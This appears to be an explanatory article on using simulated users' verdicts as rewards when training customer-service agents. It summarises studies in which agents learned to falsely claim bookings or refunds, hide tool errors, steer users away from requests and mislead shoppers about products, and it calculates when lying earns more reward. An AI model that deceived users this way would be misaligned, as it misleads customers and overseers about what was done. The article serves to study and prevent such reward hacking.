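# Simulated users as judges of task success in reinforcement learning

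## What a simulated user's verdict is and how it becomes a reward

A task-oriented conversational agent is a language model that talks with customers and acts for them, such as by looking up orders, changing flights or issuing refunds. It does this by calling tools, which are small programs that read or alter a company's database. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards behaviour that earned high rewards. This training requires far more conversations than real customers could supply, so a second language model, called the simulated user, usually plays the customer. It follows written instructions that describe a person and a goal.

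The simulated user, or another model that reads the conversation, can then judge whether each attempt met the goal. This judgment is called the verdict. When the verdict is used as the reward, training pushes the agent towards whatever produces favourable verdicts, which can include merely telling the customer that the task is done as well as actually doing it.

Developers trained dialogue systems on simulated users long before language models could play the part. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes how developers fit a statistical model of user replies to recorded dialogues, then let the system learn by trial and error against that model. The recordings alone were not enough, because the available collections held around a thousand annotated dialogues while one group's system had on the order of 10⁸⁷ possible states.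 The designer set the reward by hand, with a small penalty for each action and a large bonus for completing a task such as booking a flight. The simulator generated a goal, and the system had to help achieve it through conversation without being told what it was. *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2017) describes this arrangement, which present-day simulated users have kept. With real callers, nobody knows the goal in advance. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) therefore asked callers to a restaurant information line whether the dialogue had succeeded whenever their success predictor was unsure, and gave the system 20 points for a success, minus one per turn.

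### One episode, step by step

For example, a customer of an online shop might want a kettle exchanged and 25 dollars refunded. An episode is one complete conversation about this request, including tool calls, and it runs as follows.

1. The developer writes the customer's goal into the simulated user's instructions. The agent never receives this text. It gets the shop's rules and a list of tools.
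2. The simulated user opens with a request, and the two models take turns.
3. Between messages the agent may call tools. A successful exchange call changes the order record; a successful refund call credits the customer's card. Each call returns a result or an error message to the agent.
4. The simulated user signals that it has finished, or the conversation reaches a limit on its length.
5. A program or a model assigns the episode a number, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.
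6. The training algorithm compares that number with those of other attempts at the same task and adjusts the agent.

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran this loop with GPT-4o as the customer and Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters as the agents. It used 165 shop and airline tasks, sampled eight attempts at a task for each comparison, and capped episodes at 30 turns. The adjustment in step 6 applied only to text the agent had written, with the customer's messages and the tool results masked out so that the agent would not learn to imitate them.

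The comparison in step 6 produces the advantage, which is an episode's reward minus the average reward of the attempts at the same task:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes behaviour with a positive advantage more likely and behaviour with a negative one less likely. Suppose the agent tries the kettle task four times. In the first attempt, the exchange and the refund both go through, and the agent tells the customer so. In the second, the exchange succeeds but the refund call returns an error, and the agent tells the customer that both are done. In the third, the same error occurs, and the agent tells the customer that it could not issue the refund. In the fourth, the agent fails to find the order and gives up.

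If only the first attempt earns a reward, the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The first attempt then has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Zhao and colleagues, like most users of the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) family of algorithms, also divide by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43, which changes the advantages to +1.73 and −0.58. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. This happens when a simulated user approves everything, so the damage comes instead from a simulated user that approves some failures and rejects others.

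The second attempt will serve as the running example, and agents do fail this way in practice. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system contradicts it. On AppWorld, a test suite of tasks in everyday apps, false success made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly signal completion.

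### Where the number comes from

The reward in step 5 can come from a program that inspects the database, from the simulated user that held the conversation, or from a separate judge.

A program that compares the final database with the state the task should have produced is a state check. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a much-used benchmark around one, with 115 tasks at a shop and 50 at an airline. GPT-4 plays the customer from a short instruction. One such customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair; if she can only do one of the two, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both sums. The simulated user reads the agent's messages and none of the traffic between the agent and its tools. When it has finished, it emits a stop signal, which closes the episode and carries no opinion on whether the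 task succeeded. A program then computes

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the annotators specified, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of required information, in Mei Davis's case the strings 54.04 and 41.64, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the product of the two factors, so it is 0 if either factor is 0.

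So the simulated user in τ-bench talks with the agent but does not judge it. It still affects the score, since its answers steer the agent and its consent can set off a wrong tool call. Yao and colleagues add that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent that issues the return without asking for confirmation breaks the shop's policy and still passes. When Zhao and colleagues turned these tasks into training material, they dropped the second factor because they found that it interfered with learning to use the tools, and they rewarded only task completion.

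At the other end, the simulated user's own opinion is the reward. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give emotional support. DeepSeek-V3 played the person in distress and revised an emotion score between 0 and 100 after every reply. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward for the conversation. The agent's score on an emotional-support benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2. That benchmark uses the same kind of simulated person, by default played by the same model, so the rise is good evidence that the agent learned to please this simulated user but weak evidence about anyone else. The emotion score also measures satisfaction with the conversation, which is different from a verdict on whether a task was done, even when the same model gives both.

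A separate judge is a model that scores the conversation without taking part in it. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, point out that the model playing the user need not be the one that scores the result. The distinction between judge and user is sometimes unclear. *Unlocking the Potential of User Feedback* (2023) was an early paper to use a language model's satisfaction scores as a training reward. What it calls a user simulator reads the dialogue so far and rates the system's latest response, as a judge would.

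In the kettle example, the exchange has gone through but the refund has not, and the agent has said that both are done. A state check awards 0 because the final database lacks the refund, and τ-bench's version gives no partial credit for the exchange. The conversing user wanted both and has read nothing that contradicts the agent's claim, so it will probably approve, and the reward is 1. A separate judge that reads only the conversation is in the same position as the user. A judge that also reads the tool results can find the error message and award 0. A judge with evidence that the conversing user lacks is called a privileged judge.

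With the user's approval as the reward, the four attempts get 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The second attempt, which made the false claim, gets the same reward as the first, which really succeeded. The honest third attempt drops from −0.25 under the state check to −0.5. The second and third attempts left identical databases, so their advantages differ only because of what the agent told the customer, and training reinforces that difference.

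### Why anyone would want the user's verdict

The state check is clearly the better reward in this example, but it needs a database and a known end state, and many goals have neither. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments around simulated users and used fixed rules to judge completion wherever they could. Persuasion has no correct answer to verify, so completion there depends on whether the simulated user's attitude has changed. Emotional support has the same difficulty, and tutoring has some of it. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) finds that as researchers move from cooperative customers with a plain task to vague, emotional or strongly characterised ones, their rewards expand from a single success signal to dedicated models of what the user cares about.

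Even where a database exists, someone must write down the end state for every task, which is slow. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and tightened the wording, repeating this until they were sure that only one outcome was possible. They then ran each shop task more than 40 times and reviewed those with few or no successes. They describe the annotation as difficult and requiring a deep understanding of the domain. It produced 165 tasks, a reasonable number for a benchmark but a small one for training. Tasks with several acceptable outcomes do not fit this scheme, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business workflows, excludes them by design. A simulated user needs only the goal, and a language model can write thousands of goals.

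Customers also want things that databases do not record. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which had 451 people do the τ-bench tasks, concludes that the automatic reward does not capture the full range of task outcomes or the quality of the interaction. An agent that makes the right change and then misreports it to the customer can pass a check of the database state alone, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* acknowledges about its own scoring. An objective check can also fail a dialogue that satisfied the user. In an older example from Su and colleagues, a paid caller was told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address, but never asked for the address. The objective check recorded a failure, while the caller, who had received everything he asked for, recorded a success. The caller's verdict is the better one, because nothing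 told the system that he needed the address, and a reward based on the check would have penalized it for his omission.

Using the simulated user as the judge can also take less compute. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a simulated user to write a private assessment, including a rating from 1 to 5, before each of its messages. They argue that people often do not voice their judgement. A user who finds an answer incomplete may just rephrase the request, and an outside judge has to guess why. They trained a small assistant once on these ratings and once on the ratings of a separate, larger judge, then measured what share of the requirements on a set of task checklists the assistant met. It met 28.8% before training, 41.4% after training on the user's ratings and 41.1% after training on the judge's. The two trained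 versions are effectively tied, given standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.0 points over three sampling runs, but training on the judge's ratings took 2.24 times as much compute. The tasks were ordinary chat requests with no tools or database, so the user could read everything that mattered to the rating. Without further evidence, the result does not carry over to the kettle customer, who cannot.

### Two rates of wrong approval

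A false approval is a verdict of success on an episode in which the task failed. False approvals can be expressed as either of two rates, which can differ widely. The false-approval rate is the share of failed episodes that receive a verdict of success, P(approve | fail). The failure rate among approvals is the share of approved episodes that failed, P(fail | approve). The invented counts below are for one simulated user judging 1,000 episodes from early in an agent's training and 1,000 from later in its training.

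| | Failed | Failed, approved | Completed | Completed, approved | False-approval rate | Failure rate among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 800 | 320 | 200 | 180 | 320 / 800 = 40% | 320 / 500 = 64% |
| Late | 200 | 80 | 800 | 720 | 80 / 200 = 40% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

The simulated user is equally likely to approve a failed attempt in both rows. The share of its approvals that go to failed attempts drops from 64% to 10% only because the agent fails less often. Anyone who treats that share as a property of the user will wrongly conclude that the reward has improved, or that a user tested on a strong agent is safe to use on a weak one.

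Published names for error rates add to the confusion. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports a "false-accept rate" of 57.5%, meaning that the task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that a human panel rated as satisfying.

For training, the false-approval rate is the more direct quantity. Two attempts in the same group have the same average subtracted from their rewards, so the average cancels when one compares them. Before any division by the standard deviation, the expected advantage of a completed attempt over a failed one is therefore

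P(approve | completed) − P(approve | fail)

The gap is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 in both rows of the table. If the two probabilities were equal, the reward would not favour doing the task over failing at it. The failure rate among approvals matters more to someone who wants to keep the approved conversations, for instance as examples for later training.

Both rates average over all kinds of failure, so different patterns of approval can produce the same 40% average. The simulated user might approve each failed episode with probability 0.4, whatever the agent did, which would weaken the training signal without biasing it toward any kind of failure. Or four in ten failures might contain a false claim of success, with the user approving all of those and rejecting every failure the agent admits. In that case, a false claim would get the same reward as a completed task, so training would increase the share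 of failures that end in one, and the false-approval rate would rise too.

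## Deciding what the simulated user sees before it judges

A simulated user can judge only from what it has read, and the kettle customer reads none of the agent's tool calls or their results. A dishonest agent can therefore write the same closing message whether the refund went through or failed. If the two conversations match word for word, the user approves both with the same probability, whichever model plays the user and however strict its instructions are. The refund can affect the reward only by changing what the agent writes, so training on this verdict rewards the agent for saying it issued the refund, and rewards issuing it only as long as the agent happens to report truthfully.

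Making the simulated user more suspicious does not solve the problem, because it still cannot distinguish true claims from false ones and doubts both equally. The developer has to decide what else the user sees.

### Feedback under partial observation

The theory of this problem comes from Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. Earlier theory assumed that these evaluators see everything that happened.

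In their model, an episode is a sequence of states s with a true value G(s). The evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which sequences of states could have produced them. The evaluator's estimate of the episode's worth, G_obs(s), is the average of G under that belief. Standard training then maximises the average of G_obs, when it should maximise the average of G. With a simulated user as the judge, the probability of approval takes the place of G_obs. An episode can look better or worse than it is:

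overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Both predicted failures are defined by comparing a trained agent with a reference agent, here one that is truly optimal. The trained agent shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average G_obs are both higher than the reference agent's. The second kettle attempt is an example, because the false claim raises the customer's estimate without improving the result.

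The trained agent shows overjustification if, on average, it has a lower underestimation error than the reference agent but also a lower true value. Giving the evaluator a more accurate picture has made the agent's work worse. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving how much got done, when fifteen minutes would cover last week's work and leave time to plan the next steps. Similarly, a refund agent facing a distrustful customer might read out reference numbers and re-check the order several times.

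Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, if one agent is optimal by G_obs but not by G, and a second is optimal by G but not by G_obs, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. This follows because, for any agent, average G_obs minus average G equals average E⁺ minus average E⁻. The first agent has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the second, so this difference is larger for the first. It must therefore have a higher average E⁺, a lower average E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher G_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower G is overjustification.

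A toy example shows why adjusting how much the evaluator trusts an empty log is not enough. An agent has to install a software package, NumPy, and the evaluator reads only the log. With default settings, the log stays empty if the installation succeeds and shows an error if it fails. The agent can also skip the installation, which leaves the log empty, or turn on a detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues trained agents on this task with a synthetic evaluator. When the evaluator put a 90% probability on an empty log meaning success, the agent learned to skip the installation. At 10%, it learned to produce the detailed log. The right choice in both cases was to install with default settings, but no probability in between would have led the agent to do so. Skipping always leaves an empty log, while a default installation sometimes leaves an error, so skipping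 gets a better rating on average whenever the evaluator rates an error below an empty log.

Correcting for the blind spot afterwards works only sometimes. Lang and colleagues gave the training system exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs in four toy cases where standard training had failed. The system found the optimal behaviour in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent could suppress error messages, and a successful installation looked the same with and without the suppression, so the system could not learn the difference in value between the two from any amount of feedback. In general, any change to the values that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs leaves all the feedback unchanged, so no algorithm can detect it.

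The theory does not fully cover the simulated customer, because it assumes that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. Lang and colleagues exclude cases such as an AI system that manages someone's assets and reports gains that do not exist. The kettle agent's false claim is also such a case. The short argument above still holds if the conversation counts as part of the state, since it uses only the gap between G_obs and G, but the toy experiments by Lang and colleagues involve hidden errors and no false statements.

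They also note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would make no error on average, even without observing anything. A simulated user falls far short of this ideal. Its weights usually stay fixed while the agent changes, so its judgments reflect the same level of trust in the agent in the thousandth round of training as in the first.

### What a false claim earns

An invented example puts numbers on the incentive. Suppose the refund tool succeeds 70% of the time and the agent sees the result. The user approves a claimed success 95% of the time and an honest report of failure 10% of the time. An agent that always reports truthfully earns on average

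0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695

An agent that always claims success earns a reward of 0.95, although it completes 70% of the tasks, the same share as an honest agent. If training moves the agent from honest reporting to always claiming success, its reward rises by more than a third and no additional customer gets a refund. The simulated user's false-approval rate rises from 10% to 95%, although the user has not changed. A developer who measured that rate on an honest agent before training would have concluded that the user was fairly reliable.

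Now suppose that the user has some way of checking and catches a false claim with probability c. A caught lie earns −p, where p is a penalty that may be zero. After a failed call, lying earns 0.95 × (1 − c) − p × c on average and honesty earns 0.10. Honesty pays more when

c > (0.95 − 0.10) / (0.95 + p)

If a caught lie earns 0, the simulated user has to catch more than about 89% of lies for honesty to earn more than lying. If it catches only 80%, lying earns an average of 0.19 per attempt, almost twice what honesty earns. If a caught lie earns −1, the threshold drops to about 44%. Neither threshold depends on the tool's success rate. A more reliable tool gives the agent fewer occasions to lie, but the expected reward for lying on each occasion stays the same.

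| Reward for a caught lie | Threshold if honest failure reports win approval 10% of the time | Threshold if they win approval 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 47% |
| −1 | 44% | 23% |
| −5 | 14% | 8% |

The right-hand column shows another way to reward honesty, which is to have the user score honest failure more generously. But an agent that reports failure without trying would then get 0.50, and the margin between completing the task and giving up would shrink from 0.85 to 0.45.

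A heavy penalty also has a drawback, because checks make mistakes. If the check wrongly flags a true claim with probability f, the same formula applies with f in place of c. At a reward of −5, if the false-alarm rate were above 14%, the agent would get more reward on average by reporting failure after a success.

The calculation gives the direction of the incentive but doesn't show whether the agent will learn to lie during training. The reward can reinforce a false claim only after the agent makes one by chance, and developers train most released models to be honest.

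### The booking experiment

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a safety-trained model would learn to lie to users. In their booking-assistance environment, a user asks a chatbot to book an event, a flight, a hotel or a restaurant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 12,800 conversation openings, each containing the user's request, a question from the chatbot, the user's answer, a tool call and an error message. The user cannot see the tool call or the error. In one opening, a user wants three tickets to *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary, and the database connection fails. The model being trained takes over after the error and writes up to two replies.

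The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same model, under different instructions, wrote the user's messages and rated each of the agent's replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Training used an iterated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from examples marked good or bad and does not need matched pairs. In each round, the current agent held a batch of conversations. The top 1/16 of conversations by average rating became good examples, and the bottom 1/16 became bad ones. One pass of training on these examples produced the agent for the next round.

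The agent tended to get a low rating when it admitted the error, so it stopped admitting it. Sometimes it told users that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to question the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other conversations it carried on as if the tool call had never happened and asked for more details. The starting model did almost none of this, and the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When Williams and colleagues had the trained agent write out its reasoning before replying, it stopped inventing bookings but still did not mention the error. In its reasoning about a trip to Bali, the agent wrote that mentioning the error was not helpful.

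Williams and colleagues then tried to filter out the lies by having GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove those it judged harmful before the agent trained on them. They had expected this to work for bookings as long as the filter could see the tool calls. They showed it the calls and told it that the user could not see them and that hiding an error counted as deception. The filter stopped the agent from learning to claim bookings it had not made, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking instead, and did so more than it had without the filter. They tried several versions of this approach, including a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale and using rejected conversations as bad examples, and none was clearly best across their environments.

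This probably happened because the user's rating still determined which of the conversations that passed the filter counted as good examples. In those conversations, admitting the error still displeased the user, but gently suggesting travel at another time did not. The filter often failed to recognise that suggestion as a problem, so it kept appearing in the good examples. The filter mainly checked whether the replies were harmful rather than whether a booking existed, and a model that can read the tool logs may answer those two questions differently.

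Several features of the design made concealment easy to learn. The agent's instructions stated that the user would not know about an error unless the agent mentioned it, and the rating model's instructions stated that the user does not like errors. Because the tool never worked, no honest conversation could end in a booking. The error text also included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which may have encouraged the steering. In the calculation above, this design corresponds to very low approval of honest failure and a failure rate of 100%. The experiment is good evidence that this incentive can overcome a small model's safety training, but it is a poor guide to how often an agent with a mostly working tool would lie.

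The result is also from 2024. Williams and colleagues found harmful behaviour across their environments in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to Llama-3-8B, but all of these models are small by current standards. Newer agents also falsely claim success on AppWorld, but we can't tell from a count of these failures what training caused them. In a 2025 training experiment, described next, Liang and colleagues found the same divergence between approval and results with other algorithms, and then checked it with people. Their agents had 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models behave the same way either.

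### Taking the verdict after the outcome

A customer who wrongly believes that a refund is on its way learns the truth when the bank statement arrives. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built this delay into training. The simulated user acts on the agent's advice, sees a simulated outcome and only then gives feedback.

Their main setting is an online marketplace. The customer is shopping among three products, such as televisions, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. In some versions the customer also wants the lowest price. The chatbot sees a table with the price and eight features of each product, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask about them, then buys one of the products or nothing. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and compared pairs of conversations to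 judge which chatbot gave the more satisfactory service. The chatbots in training were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

Liang and colleagues measured what the customer actually got with a utility score:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product does not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price among the products that meet the requirement, divided by the price paid

In one example, televisions A and C have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Television B costs $1,010, and the table does not list its resolution. Buying C gives a utility of 1, and buying A gives 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. The chatbot trained on feedback given before the outcome told the customer that B also had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

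The next table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) lets the model generate new replies during training and scores them with a learned reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed set of comparisons between replies. In the hindsight rows, the customer learned only about the product it had bought. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
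|---|---|---|
| PPO, feedback before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, feedback after the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, feedback before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, feedback after the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When simulated users gave feedback before seeing the outcome, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. A utility of −0.71 is far worse than buying nothing. Since no purchase that meets the requirement scores below zero, at least 71% of the customers must have bought a product that didn't meet it. PPO did more harm than DPO, which suggests that the harm grows as the algorithm gets better at maximizing the rating.

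The simulated customer's instructions were to give a rating of 5 for clear and accurate information and 1 for misleading or incorrect information. It was therefore trying to judge accuracy but had no means of doing so.

These results come from a simulated customer, but Liang and colleagues also ran the comparison with 200 people recruited online. Each person was given one of ten shopping scenarios and one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots. Both chatbots were trained with DPO, one on feedback given before the outcome and the other on hindsight feedback. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

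| | Trained on feedback before the outcome | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, so people who had just received bad advice were about as pleased as those who had received good advice. The first rating did not correlate significantly with utility for the chatbot trained on early feedback (p = 0.47), but it did for the other (p = 0.0005). The study was limited to ten scenarios, with pre-written chatbot answers and requirements that the participants did not choose. Even so, it found that people without access to the facts make this mistake too, which rules out the explanation that only language models make it.

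### Why the outcome must not depend on the agent's claims

The gain from hindsight depends on where the simulated outcome comes from. Suppose a language model writes the kettle customer's bank statement from a prompt that includes the conversation, in which the agent falsely claims to have refunded 25 dollars. The model will probably include a 25 dollar credit in the statement. The simulated user then sees the refund confirmed and approves, so the agent would get more reward for a convincing lie than it would without hindsight.

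Liang and colleagues express the difference as two averages of the user's utility. The foresight value averages over the user's own beliefs about the world, which the agent has just influenced. The hindsight value averages over the probabilities assigned by a separate world model, and the developer can keep the conversation out of that model's prompt. The only part of the conversation the prompt needs is the customer's decision, which determines which outcome to simulate. If the chatbot talks a customer into buying television B, the prompt should include that purchase, but B's resolution should come from the product table.

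A simulator that follows this rule can still make mistakes, but the agent cannot steer them, so they weaken the training signal without rewarding any particular claim. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, utility after PPO training fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on early feedback.

The simulated outcome also has to reach far enough into the future. If the evaluator sees N steps ahead, the part of the comparison that remains unseen is at most

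γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which each further step counts for less, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. The bound shrinks steadily as N grows. For the kettle, if a card refund takes five days to appear, a statement from the second day cannot distinguish a real refund from a false promise.

The agent can still exploit whatever the outcome leaves out. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A cost $950 and B cost $770, and both had the racks, but the chatbot trained on hindsight falsely said that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A. A customer who sees only the outcome of that purchase finds adjustable racks and never learns about B. The utility is 770 / 950 = 0.81, so the customer loses less than if A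 had lacked the racks.

### Receipts, account pages, bills and queries

If the environment already has a database, a short program can turn it into something a customer might plausibly see, so the developer does not need a language model to imagine the outcome. The timing of this evidence matters more for realism than the choice of document. Showing it to the simulated user after the last message and before the verdict changes only the judgement. If the user sees it during the conversation, it will challenge the agent, and the agent will get practice with customers who know more than real ones do.

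A receipt is the simplest option. The refund tool sends the user a confirmation when it succeeds, which barely reduces realism because many shops do the same by email. The program has to deliver the receipt through a channel that the agent cannot write to, because a confirmation number typed by the agent is just another claim. A failed refund produces no receipt, and the user will not notice its absence unless the instructions say that a successful refund produces one. Receipts also describe only single actions. The user cannot tell from an exchange receipt that the agent entered the wrong address, unless the receipt includes the address.

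An account page shows the final state of the order, which makes missing and incorrect actions easier to find. For the kettle, it would list the exchange and no refund. Real customers can open such a page, but many would rate the service without doing so, so a simulated user that always checks it is more careful than the people it represents. The developer also has to leave out internal fields that no customer would see, because the simulated user might otherwise reject an episode over something a real customer would never know or care about.

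Many customers would discover a failed refund from a later bill or bank statement, which can also reveal delayed effects such as a charge for the replacement kettle. Showing it to the simulated user requires the most from the environment, which needs rules for when charges and credits post. If those rules are wrong, the simulated user will blame the agent for errors in the billing program. A bill also covers only money, so it would not show whether the exchange went through.

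Letting the simulated user query the records gives it the most information but makes it the least realistic. Customers can't search a shop's database, and a user that can is close to a privileged judge. The user also has to know what to look for, and each query adds computation to the episode. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the trained system itself, but note that getting a model to reveal what it knows is an unsolved problem. Querying the database avoids this problem because the agent does not write the answer.

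The user does not need to see the evidence in every episode. Lang and colleagues point to the option of mixing judgements based on full information, which take more resources, with less demanding ones based on partial information. The earlier calculation can be used to work out how many full-information judgements are necessary. Suppose that the user sees an account page after a random share of episodes and notices a missing refund on 80% of the pages it reads. With a reward of −1 for a caught lie, the page has to appear in about 55% of episodes, so that the user catches about 44% of lies (0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44). With a reward of 0, even showing the page after every episode would not be enough, because the user would catch only 80% of lies, and honesty earns more reward than lying only when the user catches more than 89%.

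## Setting the goal, the moment and the form of the verdict

Before training, the developer chooses how to word the simulated user's goal, when to ask for the verdict, and what kind of answer to accept. These choices affect whether a failure changes the reward. For example, if an account page shows no refund, the reward changes only if the simulated user still treats the refund as part of its goal and the verdict format lets it report that the refund is missing.

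### Wording the goal

If the goal is a single loose sentence, such as "get the kettle problem sorted out", the model has to decide afterwards what would have counted as success. A developer can avoid this by splitting the goal into parts that are each either met or not met. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, use five kinds of part:

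- task objectives, such as booking a flight
- requirements attached to an objective, such as one checked bag
- preferences among acceptable outcomes
- the user's profile, meaning relevant facts and temperament
- user policies, which are rules for the user's own behaviour, such as revealing little about oneself

Only the first three are relevant to whether the agent did its job. A simulated user that doesn't act grumpy when instructed to has played its role badly, but its verdict may still be right. The kettle customer has two objectives, the exchange and the 25 dollar refund, and could also have a requirement that the refund go to the card.

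Mehri and colleagues had GPT-4o split goals into parts and compared its lists with handmade ones for 30 goals. About 98% of the parts GPT-4o listed belonged there, and it found 95.6% of the parts it should have. For a reward, leaving out a part is worse than adding a wrong one, because nobody will check the missing part.

For a preference, the developer also needs to state what the customer would accept instead. Mehri and colleagues give the example of a traveller who prefers an aisle seat but is also fine with a window seat. The reward can be higher for the preferred option than for an acceptable one. In Qian and colleagues' travel-booking environment, the best option earns 1.0, any other correct option earns 0.8, and a wrong option earns nothing by default. For the kettle, the developer might write that another colour is acceptable but store credit is not.

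The agent should refuse some requests. Suppose the shop's rules forbid the 25 dollar refund because the customer asked too late, and the simulated user approves only if it gets the money. If three attempts correctly refuse and a fourth breaks the rule, the fourth has an advantage of +0.75 and the others have −0.25, so training teaches the agent to break the rule. The developer has to work out the right outcome in advance, in this case an exchange and an explanation but no refund, and give it to whatever model issues the verdict. The developer should leave this outcome out of the simulated user's instructions for the conversation, because a customer who already knows that the refund is impossible may not press for it, and the agent would then get no practice in refusing.

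Mehri and colleagues label an objective "attempted" when the user pursued it properly but could not complete it because of the agent or the system. They count this as a success, which is fair because they are grading the simulated user. Counting it as a success would be a mistake when rewarding the agent, because the label covers both correct refusals and incompetent failures, which need separate labels in a verdict on the agent.

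### Goal drift

A simulated user can lose track of even a well-worded goal during the conversation. In one example from Mehri and colleagues, a simulated customer accepts a refund in store credit although its instructions call for something else. In the kettle example, the card refund could fail, the agent could offer store credit, and the user could reply that this would be great. If the developer then asks the user whether it achieved its goal, it will probably say yes, because it has adopted the agent's offer as its own goal.

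This is goal drift. It produces a false approval without any false claim, so checking for lies would not catch it. If store credit is easier to issue than a card refund, training will favour an agent that offers the credit first. Real customers also settle for less than they asked for, so the developer can use a written list of acceptable substitutes to tell a reasonable concession from drift.

Mehri and colleagues examined about 50 conversations in which Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B played the user, and sorted the departures from the goal into five types. In 33% of cases, the user forgot or confused parts of the goal, for instance by returning two items when it should have returned one and exchanged the other. In 23%, it contradicted its instructions, such as by inventing credit card details it was not supposed to have. In 21%, the conversation ended at the wrong time. In 12%, the user ran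 out of turns, and in 11%, it focused on one part of the goal and neglected the rest.

Their remedy, user goal state tracking, keeps a status for every part of the goal. After each exchange, a language model reads the conversation and updates each status separately.

| Part of the goal | Starting status | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, user policy | Aligned | Becomes misaligned, permanently, at the first contradiction |
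| Preference | Misaligned | Becomes aligned once the user expresses it |
| Objective, requirement | Incomplete | Moves to attempted, then to complete |

Five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters strayed on roughly 10% to 40% of the parts, averaged over the five kinds. This range is a poor estimate of how many verdicts would be wrong. On the shop and airline tasks from τ-bench, the models attempted or completed at least 94% of their objectives but kept to only 37% to 66% of the rules for their own behaviour, and most of those lapses would not change a verdict. The tracker can also miss the drift described above. A user that asks for a card refund and later settles for store credit has expressed its preference and attempted its objective, so the tracker may pass it on both.

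Mehri and colleagues used the statuses to improve the simulated user in three stages. First, they showed the model its current goal state before each message. This raised the average success rate by up to 5.4 points, although Gemma-3-27B's score on one test set fell from 83.0% to 73.9%. Next, they fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 conversations produced by a larger model that was shown its goal state in this way, which improved on the original models by up to 11.0 points. Finally, they applied GRPO, rewarding each message with 0.5 for each of the five kinds of part it satisfied, which increased the gain to up to 14.1 points.

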